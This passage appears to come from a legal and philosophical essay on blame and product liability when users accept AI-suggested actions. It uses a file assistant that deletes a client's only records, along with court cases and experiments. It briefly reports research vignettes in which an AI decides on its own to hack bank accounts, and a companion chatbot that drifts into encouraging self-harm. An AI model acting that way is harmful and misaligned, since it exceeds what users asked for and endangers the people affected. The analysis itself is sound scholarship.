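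Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. At very steep angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

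Elish also discusses a 2015 Tesla proposal that closely resembles a suggested action. A self-driving car would wait for the driver to approve a lane change by clicking the turn signal. The car would do almost all of the work, but the click would make the lane change look like the driver's decision.

The employee is similarly exposed to blame because their name is in the log next to the deletion, while the supplier's decisions may be spread across the people who built the detector, wrote the text in the box and approved the release. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this spreading of responsibility the problem of many hands. As a result, the employee is the easiest to identify, whether or not they are the most to blame.

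Elish agrees that the operators in these accidents made serious mistakes. She objects that "human error" usually refers to the operator's error and leaves out mistakes by designers and managers.

Another objection is that operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish raises this case herself. The technicians could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became widely known only after long inquiries had blamed the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones mainly after events that attract immediate publicity. Lost accounting records would attract little publicity, but an office can also blame someone before anyone investigates.

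A harder objection is that calling someone a crumple zone assumes the blame is misplaced, which is what needs to be shown. Blame is misplaced only if the person had less control than others suppose, and the employee had more control than the pilots did. There were no alarms, the files were in no danger until the click, and refusing was safe. But the employee did not control what the box disclosed. The concept therefore applies better to the supplier's misleading description than to the employee's failure to open a single file. It is a reason to look beyond the last person who acted, but it does not measure how much blame that person deserves.

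### Sorting cases by whose plan it was

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, asks whose plan a harmful step belonged to. The framework draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who understands intentions as parts of plans that shape a person's later choices and have to fit together. AI systems do not share plans with people in Bratman's full sense, but they can break a goal into steps and adjust to feedback, so users may treat them as partners. The framework distinguishes these cases:

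| Interaction | Example | Who answers for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The human controls each step and uses the AI as a tool | A search engine or calculator | The ordinary rules for defective products apply |
| The AI follows the human's aim and chooses the means | An agent told to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos agrees to a sponsorship costing about $31,000 | Often the developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
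| The human carries out the AI's plan | Lawyers file a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT invented | Depends on what the AI disclosed and whether the human checked |
| The AI drifts toward an aim that no human gave it or approved | A companion chatbot starts encouraging self-harm | The developer |

Yao would have courts classify a case by asking four questions about the specific harmful step. Did a human set a general objective? Does a chain of smaller goals or software actions connect that objective to the harmful step? Did the system's permissions allow the step? And did the system cross a high-risk boundary, such as doing something irreversible or affecting a third party, without confirmation?

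This is better than asking whether "the user" or "the AI" did it, because one incident can contain several kinds of interaction. It also links the user's responsibility to what the product showed them. A professional who follows advice should question it, but can do so properly only if the product shows its sources and uncertainty. The framework relies on detailed logs, and Yao would count missing logs against the company that controlled them.

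An unrequested deletion with one-click acceptance does not fit neatly into any row of the table. The employee had no aim for the assistant to follow. The assistant supplied the plan, but the employee did not carry it out, since the software deleted the files after a single click. Drift also lacks a human objective, but it means pursuing an aim that the system never put to a human for approval, and the file assistant did ask the employee to approve the deletion.

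One solution is to divide the case into stages, as Yao does with other mixed cases. Before the click, the assistant is advising a human, so the main issue is whether the box gave the employee enough information to question the advice. After the click, the assistant carries out an aim the employee has adopted. But that aim could be described as "delete these 4,000 files," in which case the assistant did exactly what the employee approved, or as "delete duplicates," in which case deleting the client's only copies went beyond the approval. The four questions do not determine which description to use.

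The framework also requires agents to describe high-risk actions and get confirmation before taking them. The deletion box appears to meet this requirement, and the confirmation then becomes evidence against the employee. Yao applies a stricter test to users who switch on an autonomous mode. Giving up control counts against them if the waiver was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. The same test would work well for one-click acceptance. Under it, the employee's consent to deleting the listed files was specific but poorly informed, because the employee knew little about what the files were.

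Yao proposes how liability should work, mainly under American law, but has not tested the framework against court decisions. Yao also acknowledges that approval fatigue could weaken confirmation requests, one of the framework's main safeguards.

### Experiments on blame

Psychologists have studied how people assign blame in situations that resemble parts of the file case. Their results can show which features affect people's judgments, but not who deserves blame.

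In *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020), students chatted with a partner about who should get a place on a lifeboat. The partner secretly worked for the researchers and, in some conversations, refused to agree on anything. Some students used an ordinary messaging app, and others used one that offered short AI-written replies. The researchers analyzed 98 conversations.

After a failed conversation, students using the ordinary app gave their partner 83.5 percent of the responsibility on average, while students using the app with suggested replies gave the partner 64 percent. The second group gave the AI a typical share of 7.5 percent, excluding the highest and lowest answers. The share students gave themselves did not differ significantly between the groups. Here students shifted some of a human's blame to the AI, the reverse of the pattern Elish describes.

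But this experiment did not test acceptance, because the partner never used a suggested reply, although the students could not have known that. Each of the two failed-conversation groups had only 24 students, and the groups used different apps, so something other than the suggestions could have affected their answers. The students also had to make the shares of responsibility add up to 100 percent, so any share they assigned to the AI left less for the humans.

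In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) measured punishment with real money. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some read advice from an AI or a person before choosing. Then 633 other people judged their choices and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment. Each point spent took three points from the decision-maker.

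| What the selfish decision-maker had read | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 |
| AI advice to be selfish | 4.33 |
| Human advice to be selfish | 4.35 |
| AI advice to be generous | 6.03 |
| Human advice to be generous | 6.21 |

Bad advice reduced punishment by about 20 percent, whether it came from an AI or a person. This fits the view that a suggestion partly excuses the person who accepts it. People who ignored good advice received more punishment, which suggests that an employee who clicked past a clear warning would get less sympathy.

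The evaluators also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (the decision-maker alone) to 100 (the adviser alone). When someone followed selfish advice, the average was about 36 if the adviser was an AI and 38 if it was a human. Leib and colleagues note that a single scale may have encouraged people to treat responsibility as a "fixed pie." The experiment varied whether decision-makers received advice, but not who came up with the selfish option, because they already had both options in front of them.

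Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, came closer to varying who started the action. In their first study, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI to make money. The AI did so by hacking bank accounts. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78.4 and the user 45. Further studies changed who chose the goal, who chose the method and who did the hacking:

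| Scenario | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to hack, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| The human asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells the human to hack, and the human does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money, and the human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

When the AI did the hacking and chose the method, it made almost no difference whether the human or the AI had chosen the goal. The human received about 87 points of blame both when telling the AI to hack and when hacking on the AI's orders. These results suggest that people may not excuse someone just because the idea came from an AI. But the second comparison also changed who did the hacking, so it does not isolate the effect of who started the action.

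The file case falls between these scenarios, because the AI proposed the action, the employee agreed and the AI carried it out. Hacking a bank is also a deliberate crime, while the employee made a mistake, and people may be more forgiving of someone who approves a suggestion that looks harmless.

Another study by Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. When the user had asked only for money and the developer had skipped security tests, participants blamed the user less than when the story left the developer out, even though the new version also mentioned that the user had left the AI unsupervised. Ratings of the AI hardly changed. Participants rated developers similarly whether they had skipped the tests or had found the danger and released the product anyway, though the user's instructions also differed between those two stories.

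People seem to blame one person less when they learn about another, even when the rating scales don't require it, and they may do this for poor reasons. When the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that acted on its instructions, the user's average blame fell from about 50 to 28, although the user had made the same request. If describing the software's parts can shift blame that much, intuitions about the file case are weak evidence of who is at fault.

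A more direct experiment would keep the list, the box, the click and the loss the same. Half the participants would read that the employee had asked for a clean-up, and the other half that the assistant had proposed it. All of them would then rate the employee, the supplier and the accounting firm on separate scales.

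## When a suggestion makes a product defective

The assistant deleted exactly the files on its list, so the accounting firm's copy of the product worked as the supplier had built it. Any defect was in the design, which every customer received. The client could blame the detector's failure to compare file contents, the label "duplicates," the single button for deleting 4,000 files, or the lack of any way to restore them.

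American states differ on whether such a claim falls under strict liability or negligence. When the alleged defect is in the design, liability under either usually depends on whether the supplier should have made the product safer.

### Tests for a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The word "duplicates" helps the client because ordinary users would expect software that offers to delete duplicates to have compared the files.

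The test works less well when ordinary people have no idea how safe a product can be. California's Supreme Court limited the test for this reason in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case about how a car should perform in a collision. Few office workers could say how often an AI model should mistake an original for a copy. The test therefore suits a complaint about the label better than one about the detector's error rate.

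A warning shown only to the employee may also weaken the client's claim. If the box had stated "contents not compared," an ordinary user would have expected some mistakes, and the supplier could argue that the assistant was no more dangerous than expected.

The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. Judge Learned Hand put a similar idea into a formula for negligence in 1947. A person should take a precaution if

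B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss and L is its size. Many states also expect the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the danger. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that summarizes American law, adopted that requirement in its 1998 restatement of product liability law.

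Suppose the employee catches 45 percent of wrong lists, the same rate at which Hossain and colleagues' participants caught unsafe requests in an ordinary prompt. If one list in 50 is wrong and the average loss is $500, the expected loss per suggestion is 0.02 × 0.55 × $500, or $5.50. The table compares this design with three alternatives, assuming that comparing contents costs 10 cents per list and prevents nine in ten losses, and that keeping deleted files for 90 days costs 20 cents and cuts the average loss to $25.

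| Design | Expected loss | Added cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing box | $5.50 | None | $5.50 |
| Box organized by the action's overall effect | $2.42 | $0.28 | $2.70 |
| Software compares the files' contents | $0.55 | $0.10 | $0.65 |
| Deleted files stay recoverable | $0.28 | $0.20 | $0.48 |

All three alternatives cost much less than the losses they prevent. Evidence that users check poorly strengthens the client's case, because a supplier that knows its users click through prompts has more reason to build in other protection. At the 13.6 percent catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, a 10-cent comparison would prevent $7.78 of the $8.64 expected loss.

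The supplier could also have left out suggestions about duplicates, and the assistant would still have done the rest of its job. At a 45 percent catch rate, leaving them out would have been better by $3.54 per suggestion. The supplier might object that this reasoning would rule out a useful feature because one version was flawed. But the client would only have to argue that the supplier should have withheld the suggestions until it had a better detector or recoverable deletion.

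The supplier could reply that the alternatives look obvious only in hindsight, but that reply is not strong here because ordinary software has compared files for decades. Nor is it a strong reply that reading every file raises privacy concerns, since the assistant already had access to the drive. The client would have a weaker case if the assistant had suggested a tactless email, because no simple program can check whether a message will offend its reader.

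### The duty to warn

A supplier can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger that it knew or should have known about and that users would probably not notice. The supplier knew that its detector did not compare contents, but the employee could not tell this from the box. The employee would probably not read a warning in the terms of service before accepting, but might see "contents not compared" next to the Accept button.

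The client would also have to show that a warning would have made a difference. Some states presume that people follow adequate warnings, but suppliers can use the research on approval fatigue as evidence against that presumption. By the method used earlier for dark patterns, Hossain and colleagues' results imply that exact details would have prevented at least 21 percent of the unsafe approvals given with a brief prompt, and that their best screen would have prevented at least 56 percent. The client would therefore do better to propose a redesigned screen than an extra line of text.

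A warning does not necessarily excuse a danger that the supplier could have removed. Under the American Law Institute's restatement, a supplier should generally adopt a safer design, where one is reasonable, rather than rely on a warning. This approach makes sense for suggested actions because warnings depend on users being attentive, and repeated prompts make them less so.

### Lowe v. Cerner

In *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), the Fourth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered a similar dispute over hospital software. The court was deciding whether the case should go to trial, so it described the facts in the light most favorable to the patient.

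On April 5, 2016, the surgeon Alexandria Booth removed the gallbladder of Michael Taylor, who was 25 and had sleep apnea. Booth wanted a monitor to measure his blood oxygen continuously until he went home the next day. An alarm would wake him and alert the staff if the level fell too low.

Booth entered the order at 4:34 p.m. in software the hospital had bought from Cerner. The entry screen filled in the current date and time as the start. Booth then chose "daily" from one menu and "once" from another. Choosing "once" moved the start to 10:00 the next morning, a default the hospital had based on when its pharmacy filled medication orders. But the entry screen still showed 4:34 p.m. The hospital could not change that display because Cerner had hard-coded it.

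The software then added the order to a list of 30 orders that Booth had to sign. The list included the 10:00 start, but it showed details for only the first few orders, and the oxygen order was last. Booth would have had to scroll through several screens to read them all. The software let her approve all 30 at once without scrolling, and she did.

Nobody monitored Taylor's oxygen continuously that night. His vital signs were normal at 5:01 a.m., but the staff missed the next check, due around 9:00. At about 10:30, Booth found him unresponsive. He had suffered brain damage from a lack of oxygen and can no longer walk, bathe or use the bathroom on his own. Both sides accepted that continuous monitoring would have prevented the injury.

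Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer, and sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial judge gave Cerner summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence couldn't support a verdict for the other side. The appeals court overturned that decision by two votes to one and sent both of Lowe's claims, negligent design and failure to warn, back for trial.

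Virginia law let Lowe establish Cerner's duty through government safety standards, industry standards or reasonable consumer expectations. Lowe did not dispute that Cerner's software had passed a federal certification program for health records, but the majority held that she could still rely on industry standards or consumer expectations.

One of her experts, Ross Koppel, used a federal protocol for testing whether health record software leads users into errors. He concluded that the entry screen gave doctors inadequate feedback about what the software had done automatically. Another expert, Peter Elkin, used a standard from a health technology nonprofit that calls for "forgiveness," meaning software should help users avoid errors or recover from them easily. The majority contrasted this evidence with an earlier case about a ladder, in which the expert wanted extra bracing that industry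 standards did not require and had not tested the ladder against those standards.

**User expectations.** Booth testified that Cerner's software behaved differently from a competitor's product she had used at another medical center. The test under Virginia law is what users in general can reasonably expect, so one user's surprise is not enough. But Koppel also cited published research, including a study of a system that moved the start of "daily" medication to 8:00 a.m. The majority decided that a jury could find a defect based on this evidence.

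In 2009, seven years before Taylor's operation, a physician complained that Cerner's software had delayed a patient's medication until the next day. Cerner made the start time brighter on that hospital's screens so that physicians would notice it. The trial judge treated the complaint as a request for a different font color and noted that it mentioned no harm. The majority held that the complaint had put Cerner on notice, because the danger of overriding a doctor's order was apparent even if that patient was unhurt. The layout of the 30-order list could not support a warning claim by itself, but it remained relevant to the claim about the start time.

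Cerner also blamed Booth's mistake, the nurses' lapses, and the hospital's settings and lack of training. The trial judge had required Lowe's experts to rule out such causes. The majority rejected that requirement because under Virginia law an injury can have several legal causes. Lowe had to show only that the injury would not have happened without Cerner's negligence and followed from it in a natural sequence. Cerner could still try to prove that someone else's negligence was a superseding cause.

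Judge Wilkinson dissented, mainly over causation. An anesthesiologist had also requested continuous monitoring in a handwritten note, and nobody had acted on it. The staff also did not question Booth's delayed order, though it was inconsistent with two others she had placed. Wilkinson argued that they might have ignored a correct order too, in which case the software's faults made no difference. But Booth did not know whether the staff had received the note or ignored it, which is a good reason to let a jury hear the evidence.

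Wilkinson added that the hospital had used the software for six years without mishap and that the true start time was on the list. He thought that Lowe had sued Cerner only because it could pay, that jurors might decide out of sympathy, and that such lawsuits could discourage technology that makes patients safer. His concern about innovation is reasonable, but the six-year record is weaker evidence than it seems because it does not show how often the software delayed an order without hurting anyone.

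The appeals court did not find Cerner negligent, and it is unclear how the case ended. The opinion is unpublished, so it is not binding precedent in the Fourth Circuit.

### What carries over to AI suggestions

The 10:00 default came from ordinary software, not AI. Booth had also asked for the monitoring, so the software altered her request instead of proposing an action. But like the deletion box, it gave a professional a false impression and let one click approve a long list.

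The professional's click did not end the case against the supplier, even though anyone who scrolled far enough could have seen the correct time. The accounting firm's client could similarly argue that a link to 4,000 file names does not correct a misleading label. The employee was also less likely than Booth to notice the mistake. Booth knew when she wanted the monitoring to start, so a 10:00 start would have looked wrong if she had seen it. The employee had no plan to delete files and nothing to compare the list with.

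The hospital had chosen the 10:00 default, but Cerner had designed the misleading display and group approval. The supplier of the file assistant is in a similar position. The accounting firm gave the assistant permission to delete files, but the supplier decided how it would identify and describe duplicates. An earlier complaint about a lost original could put the supplier on notice, even if that customer had a backup.

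The client would face some problems that Lowe did not. A court might treat lost records as pure economic loss, whereas Taylor suffered a physical injury. Lowe's experts could also cite usability standards written for health records, but general guidelines for AI products might seem as vague as the principles courts rejected in earlier cases.

Boranian, on a blog about drug and device law, questions whether courts can set a standard of care for software, since developers can always add another improvement. Boranian also asks why usability standards should displace certification criteria that Cerner had met. These concerns are fair when the claim is that a product lacks some new feature, but less persuasive when a screen shows the wrong time or labels files as duplicates without comparing them.

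### Whether a suggestion is a product

Nobody in *Lowe* seems to have disputed that the software was a product, perhaps because Virginia does not allow strict product liability, as Boranian notes. In states that do, a supplier can try to defeat a strict liability claim by arguing that it provided only information or a service. Most US decisions up to 2023 suggested that computerized information was not a product, according to Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023).

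Courts hesitate to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to choose which wild mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which are technical tools for pilots, and suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might also count as a product.

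In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury considered the claims.

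Under that distinction, the file assistant's permanent deletion, one-click approval and failure to compare contents look like product features. The word "duplicates" is harder to classify, because it is both a message and part of the control that starts the deletion. If a chatbot had only advised the employee to delete the files by hand, the case would look more like the mushroom encyclopedia case.

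### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output as free speech. The judge was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. Even if a court treated the words in the deletion box as speech, the client could still base a claim on the deletion, which is an action. A claim about the wording comes closer to restricting speech, but American law has long allowed liability for misleading commercial statements and for failures to warn.

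Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

*Goddard v. Google* (2009) applied Section 230 to suggestions. Jenna Goddard sued over fraudulent ads for mobile phone subscriptions. She alleged that Google had encouraged the fraud with a tool that suggested keywords to advertisers, such as "free ringtone" when they entered "ringtone." A federal judge in California dismissed the case, reasoning that the tool was neutral because advertisers could adopt or reject its suggestions.

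A supplier could make the same argument about an Accept button, but it would struggle to show that the information came from someone else. Advertisers wrote the ads that misled Goddard, while the assistant itself labeled the accounting firm's files as duplicates. Section 230 might help more if an assistant suggested buying something and a seller's false description caused the harm.

Claims about a company's own design may also fall outside Section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that showed a user's speed. The parents alleged that the filter had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously, and their claim did not depend on anything another user had posted.

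The First Amendment and Section 230 defenses can also undermine each other. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court treated TikTok's video recommendations as the company's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. A supplier that claims First Amendment protection for a suggestion as its own speech will therefore find it harder to argue that someone else provided the information.

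### The EU's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes most of the doubt about whether software is a product. It covers software that customers install, use online or receive for free, and its recitals (introductory explanations) list AI systems as software. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. The original text applied only from December 10, but the old rules covered only products placed on the market before December 9. A correction in May 2026 closed this one-day gap.

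An older assistant could come under the new rules if its supplier substantially modifies it. For example, a supplier might launch an assistant in 2025 to answer questions and later have it offer to delete files. If the supplier's first risk assessment did not foresee that change, and the change creates a new hazard, the recitals to the European Union's rules suggest treating the modified assistant as a new product.

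Information is not a product under the directive, but software can cause damage by running, according to the directive's recitals. The file assistant caused damage this way when it deleted the files. If a chatbot had only advised someone to delete them, its supplier could still argue that the harm came from information.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's presentation, design, reasonably foreseeable use and intended users, and the effect of any ability it has to learn after release.

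The recitals are especially helpful to someone harmed by an accepted suggestion. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes by a machine operator who loses concentration. A claimant could argue by analogy that suppliers should expect office workers to accept long lists without reading them. A warning such as "check all files before accepting" cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. However, a later improvement, such as comparing file contents, does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

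**Evidence.** Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once a claim is plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. In a case like the file case, that evidence could include test results, earlier complaints and old versions of the box. Courts must presume a defect in any of these situations:

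- The supplier fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to provide.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

Calling an original file a duplicate may look like an obvious malfunction, but the deletion may have destroyed the files needed to prove it. A claimant who faces excessive technical or scientific difficulty in proving the case needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court must then presume it. Under the recitals, the claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is difficult. The supplier can rebut all of these presumptions.

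**Losses covered.** The directive compensates only natural persons, not companies, for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes, and the recitals extend that exclusion to data people use both privately and professionally. This greatly limits its value in the file case:

| What the assistant deleted | Likely result under the directive |
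|---|---|
| A client company's records | No compensation, because the victim is a company |
| A self-employed client's business records | No compensation, because the client used the data professionally |
| A private client's household records | Uncertain, because the client's use was private but the accounting firm's was professional |
| The employee's holiday photographs, with no backup | Compensation for financial losses, such as the cost of recovery |
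| The same photographs, with a free backup | Probably no financial loss to compensate |

Whether the employee could also recover for the sentimental value of the photographs depends on national law. Pure economic loss does not trigger liability under the directive either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses from its AI agent, and explains that the directive does not make sellers of such agents liable for lost money. The accounting firm's client would have to claim under contract or national negligence law instead, which the directive still allows.

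For losses the directive covers, suppliers cannot use contract terms to exclude their liability to the victim, so a clause making users responsible for everything they accept would not protect them. The supplier's liability would not be reduced because someone other than the victim carelessly accepted the suggestion, although the victim's own fault could reduce it.

A supplier can avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This defense might help if an AI model failed in a way no researcher could have discovered, but it would not help a supplier that never compared the files.

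The victim can also choose which of several companies to claim against. A company that puts its own name on someone else's assistant counts as a manufacturer. The maker of a defective component may be liable too, and the importer may be liable if the manufacturer is outside the EU.

### National adoption

The directive does not apply directly, so each EU country must pass its own law by December 9, 2026. In an overview updated on August 17, 2026, the law firm Covington (2025) counted three countries that had done so (Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania) and eight that had published bills, including Germany. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).

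Some countries will probably miss the deadline. On December 4, five days before it, *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed 13 countries without significant public progress, including France, Spain and Poland, although Lithuania has since acted. Until a late country passes its law, victims there may have to rely on older rules that do not clearly cover software.

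The national laws may also differ, even though the directive generally forbids stricter or weaker rules. Finland's draft leaves out the defense for undiscoverable defects, while Germany keeps it with an exception. Finland's and Sweden's drafts also drop the word "excessive" from the rule about difficulties of proof, which could make a defect easier to prove. Denmark's draft would expressly let courts order a supplier to compile existing information into new documents, while Finland's would limit orders to evidence that already exists. In a dispute over a suggested action, a Danish claimant might get a summary of how often users accepted wrong lists, while a Finnish claimant might get only the raw logs.

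A separate EU proposal on AI liability would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents involving AI agents have revived the debate. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back. New rules for fault-based claims could help the accounting firm's client more than the directive does, because they could cover a company's lost business records.

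## Whether the user's acceptance protects the supplier

If the accounting firm's client sues, the supplier will point out that the employee saw the offer, was free to refuse it and clicked Accept. On that basis, it could argue that the acceptance was a superseding cause, that the danger was obvious, that the firm misused the product, that someone knowingly took the risk, or that the contract made the firm responsible. A superseding cause would end the client's claim against the supplier, while some of the other defenses would only reduce what the supplier pays.

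### Superseding cause

An injury can have several causes, so an act is not a superseding cause just because it came last. A concurring opinion in the Washington Supreme Court's decision in *Ruth Scott et al. v. Amazon.com, Inc* (Whitener, 2026) explains the usual test. A jury decides whether the later act broke the causal connection and whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it. A judge can decide these questions instead only if the later act was so extraordinary or unexpected that reasonable people could not disagree.

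The supplier could hardly call the acceptance extraordinary, because it used the box to ask for it. It would have to argue that it did not expect anyone to accept a wrong list. But if it shows the box a million times and 2 percent of the lists are wrong, employees who catch nine in ten of those will still accept 2,000. At the 13.6 percent catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, they will accept 17,280.

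Under the American Law Institute's second restatement of tort law, someone's careless act does not end a defendant's liability if the chance of that act is part of what makes the defendant's conduct negligent. This rule fits the file case closely, because one reason for the product to compare the files' contents is that employees will not. The supplier therefore can't rely on an employee's failure to compare them as a defense.

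The supplier's defense would be stronger if the employee had recognized the client's records on the list and accepted the suggestion out of spite, because a supplier has less reason to expect sabotage than a hasty acceptance. The defense might also succeed if the deleted files had gone to a recycle bin and the firm's IT manager had emptied it even though the client had said its originals were missing.

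### Scott v. Amazon

The buyers' later act in *Scott* was much more deliberate than a hasty click. Four people aged 17 to 27 died by suicide in 2020 and 2021, using a lethal chemical they had bought on Amazon. Their families sued the company for negligence under Washington's product liability statute.

The families allege that Amazon knew how some customers were using the chemical and kept selling it to anyone, without checking ages, although it had no household use. They say parents had been contacting Amazon's customer service about such deaths since 2018, and that Congress later sent the company a warning. Two other online marketplaces stopped selling the chemical in 2019 and 2020. The families also accuse Amazon of deleting reviews in which grieving relatives described what had happened.

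The families' allegations about recommendations come closest to describing a suggested action. Customers who viewed the chemical allegedly saw recommendations for other products that could help them carry out a suicide, and later received reminder emails with advertisements. When customers typed the chemical's name, the search box allegedly suggested adding the word "suicide." Two of the four people who died had bought a second product along with the chemical. The families would still have to prove that a recommendation led to either purchase.

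The trial judge refused to dismiss the case, but the Court of Appeals reversed in 2024. It agreed that Amazon owed its customers reasonable care but held that the suicides were a superseding cause. It relied on a 1930 case in which a taxi injured a man who later took his own life. His widow could have recovered damages only by showing that he had acted in delirium or on an uncontrollable impulse caused by his injuries.

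On February 19, 2026, the Washington Supreme Court let the families' claims proceed. Writing for the majority, Whitener contrasted the taxi case with a 1971 case about a hospital that already knew a patient was at risk of suicide. Because the known risk gave the hospital a reason to protect the patient, it could not treat the patient's act as an unexpected event that ended its responsibility. The families allege that Amazon had similar knowledge. The majority held that suicide is not automatically a superseding cause and that a jury should decide whether these deaths were a foreseeable result of selling the chemical.

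The court was ruling on allegations, which Washington judges presume to be true at that stage. They dismiss a case only if no set of facts could justify compensation. The court did not find that Amazon had been negligent or had caused the deaths, and Amazon can still dispute the facts and raise other defenses. EPIC's *Washington Supreme Court Allows “Suicide Kit” Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* (2026) notes that related cases, which had been waiting for the decision, can now go ahead.

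Justice González agreed with the result and wrote separately about the recommendations. González saw no difference between marketing the products together online and putting them side by side on a shop shelf, and wrote that if the families prove their allegations, a jury could find that Amazon acted recklessly or even intentionally. González also rejected the idea that algorithms are neutral, because Amazon created these to sell more products.

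The judge in *Goddard v. Google* gave more weight to the freedom to refuse a suggestion, but that case was about Section 230, so the two opinions do not directly conflict. The comparison with a shelf is also limited, because a shopkeeper knows what is on the shelf, whereas software can pair two products because past customers bought both, without any employee noticing. The families' case is therefore stronger if they can show that Amazon knew about the pairing and left it in place.

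Justice Mungia would have abolished the old rule about suicide. He argued that a person who acts under overwhelming pain does not act voluntarily in the legal sense, just as a confession obtained with electric shocks is not voluntary. He added that the rule dates from a time when claimants who were even slightly at fault recovered nothing. Washington ended that bar in 1973 by adopting comparative fault. Justice Gordon McCloud agreed with most of this but did not want to replace a rule that suicide is always a superseding cause with a rule that it never is.

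If even a user's deliberate act does not automatically protect the seller, a careless click should not either. But the file assistant's supplier may have known less than Amazon allegedly did. The families say Amazon was warned for years, while the supplier may never have received a complaint.

A supplier can learn about a danger from its own data as well as from complaints. EPIC, a privacy organization, argued in a brief that Amazon's extensive tracking of customers undermined its claim that it could not know who was vulnerable. The file assistant's supplier may have similar records. If its logs show that employees usually accept a list of 4,000 files within three seconds, the supplier can't plausibly claim that it expected them to read the list.

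### Obvious danger, misuse and accepted risk

Amazon also argued that it had no duty to protect customers from a danger that was "obvious or known," or from misuse of a product that worked as it should. The majority replied that misuse and assumption of risk are affirmative defenses and do not cancel a seller's duty. The defendant has to raise such defenses and normally has to prove them.

Amazon asked how many reports of misuse would oblige a retailer to stop selling a product, and warned that the families' theory could create liability after just one. The majority thought this overstated the effect of letting a case proceed. But the question is fair, and an AI supplier could ask it too. The supplier might learn very little from one complaint among a million deletions, but a single complaint that explains exactly why the detector fails might be enough to require a correction.

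To argue that the danger was obvious, the supplier would have to show that ordinary users would recognize it without help. This defense works best against a claim for failure to warn, because people already know, for example, that a knife is sharp. In many states it does not automatically defeat a design claim, since a guard on a machine can protect workers who overlook an obvious blade. In the file case, the defense should fail against both kinds of claim. The danger was that some of the files were not duplicates, but the box described them as duplicates. If the box had included the words "contents not compared," the supplier would have a better answer to the warning claim, but the danger would still not have been obvious to the client, who never saw the box.

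To argue misuse, the supplier would generally have to show that someone used the product in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen. An employee who clicks a button in the supplier's dialog box is using the product as intended. The supplier would have a better argument if its setup guide had told customers to connect the assistant only to drives with backups and the firm had ignored that instruction. Even then, if the supplier could see that a third of its customers had no backups, it could have foreseen the problem and made the assistant refuse to delete files from drives without backups.

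**Assumption of risk** requires that the victim knew of the specific risk, understood it and freely chose to take it. The defense fails against the client, who neither took that risk nor authorized the employee to take it. Even the employee knew at most that AI sometimes makes mistakes, not that this list might contain a client's only records.

The defense would be much stronger if the employee had agreed to permanently delete their own holiday photographs after reading that the assistant had not compared them. Even then, courts in many states would treat that choice as a form of comparative fault and reduce the compensation instead of refusing it.

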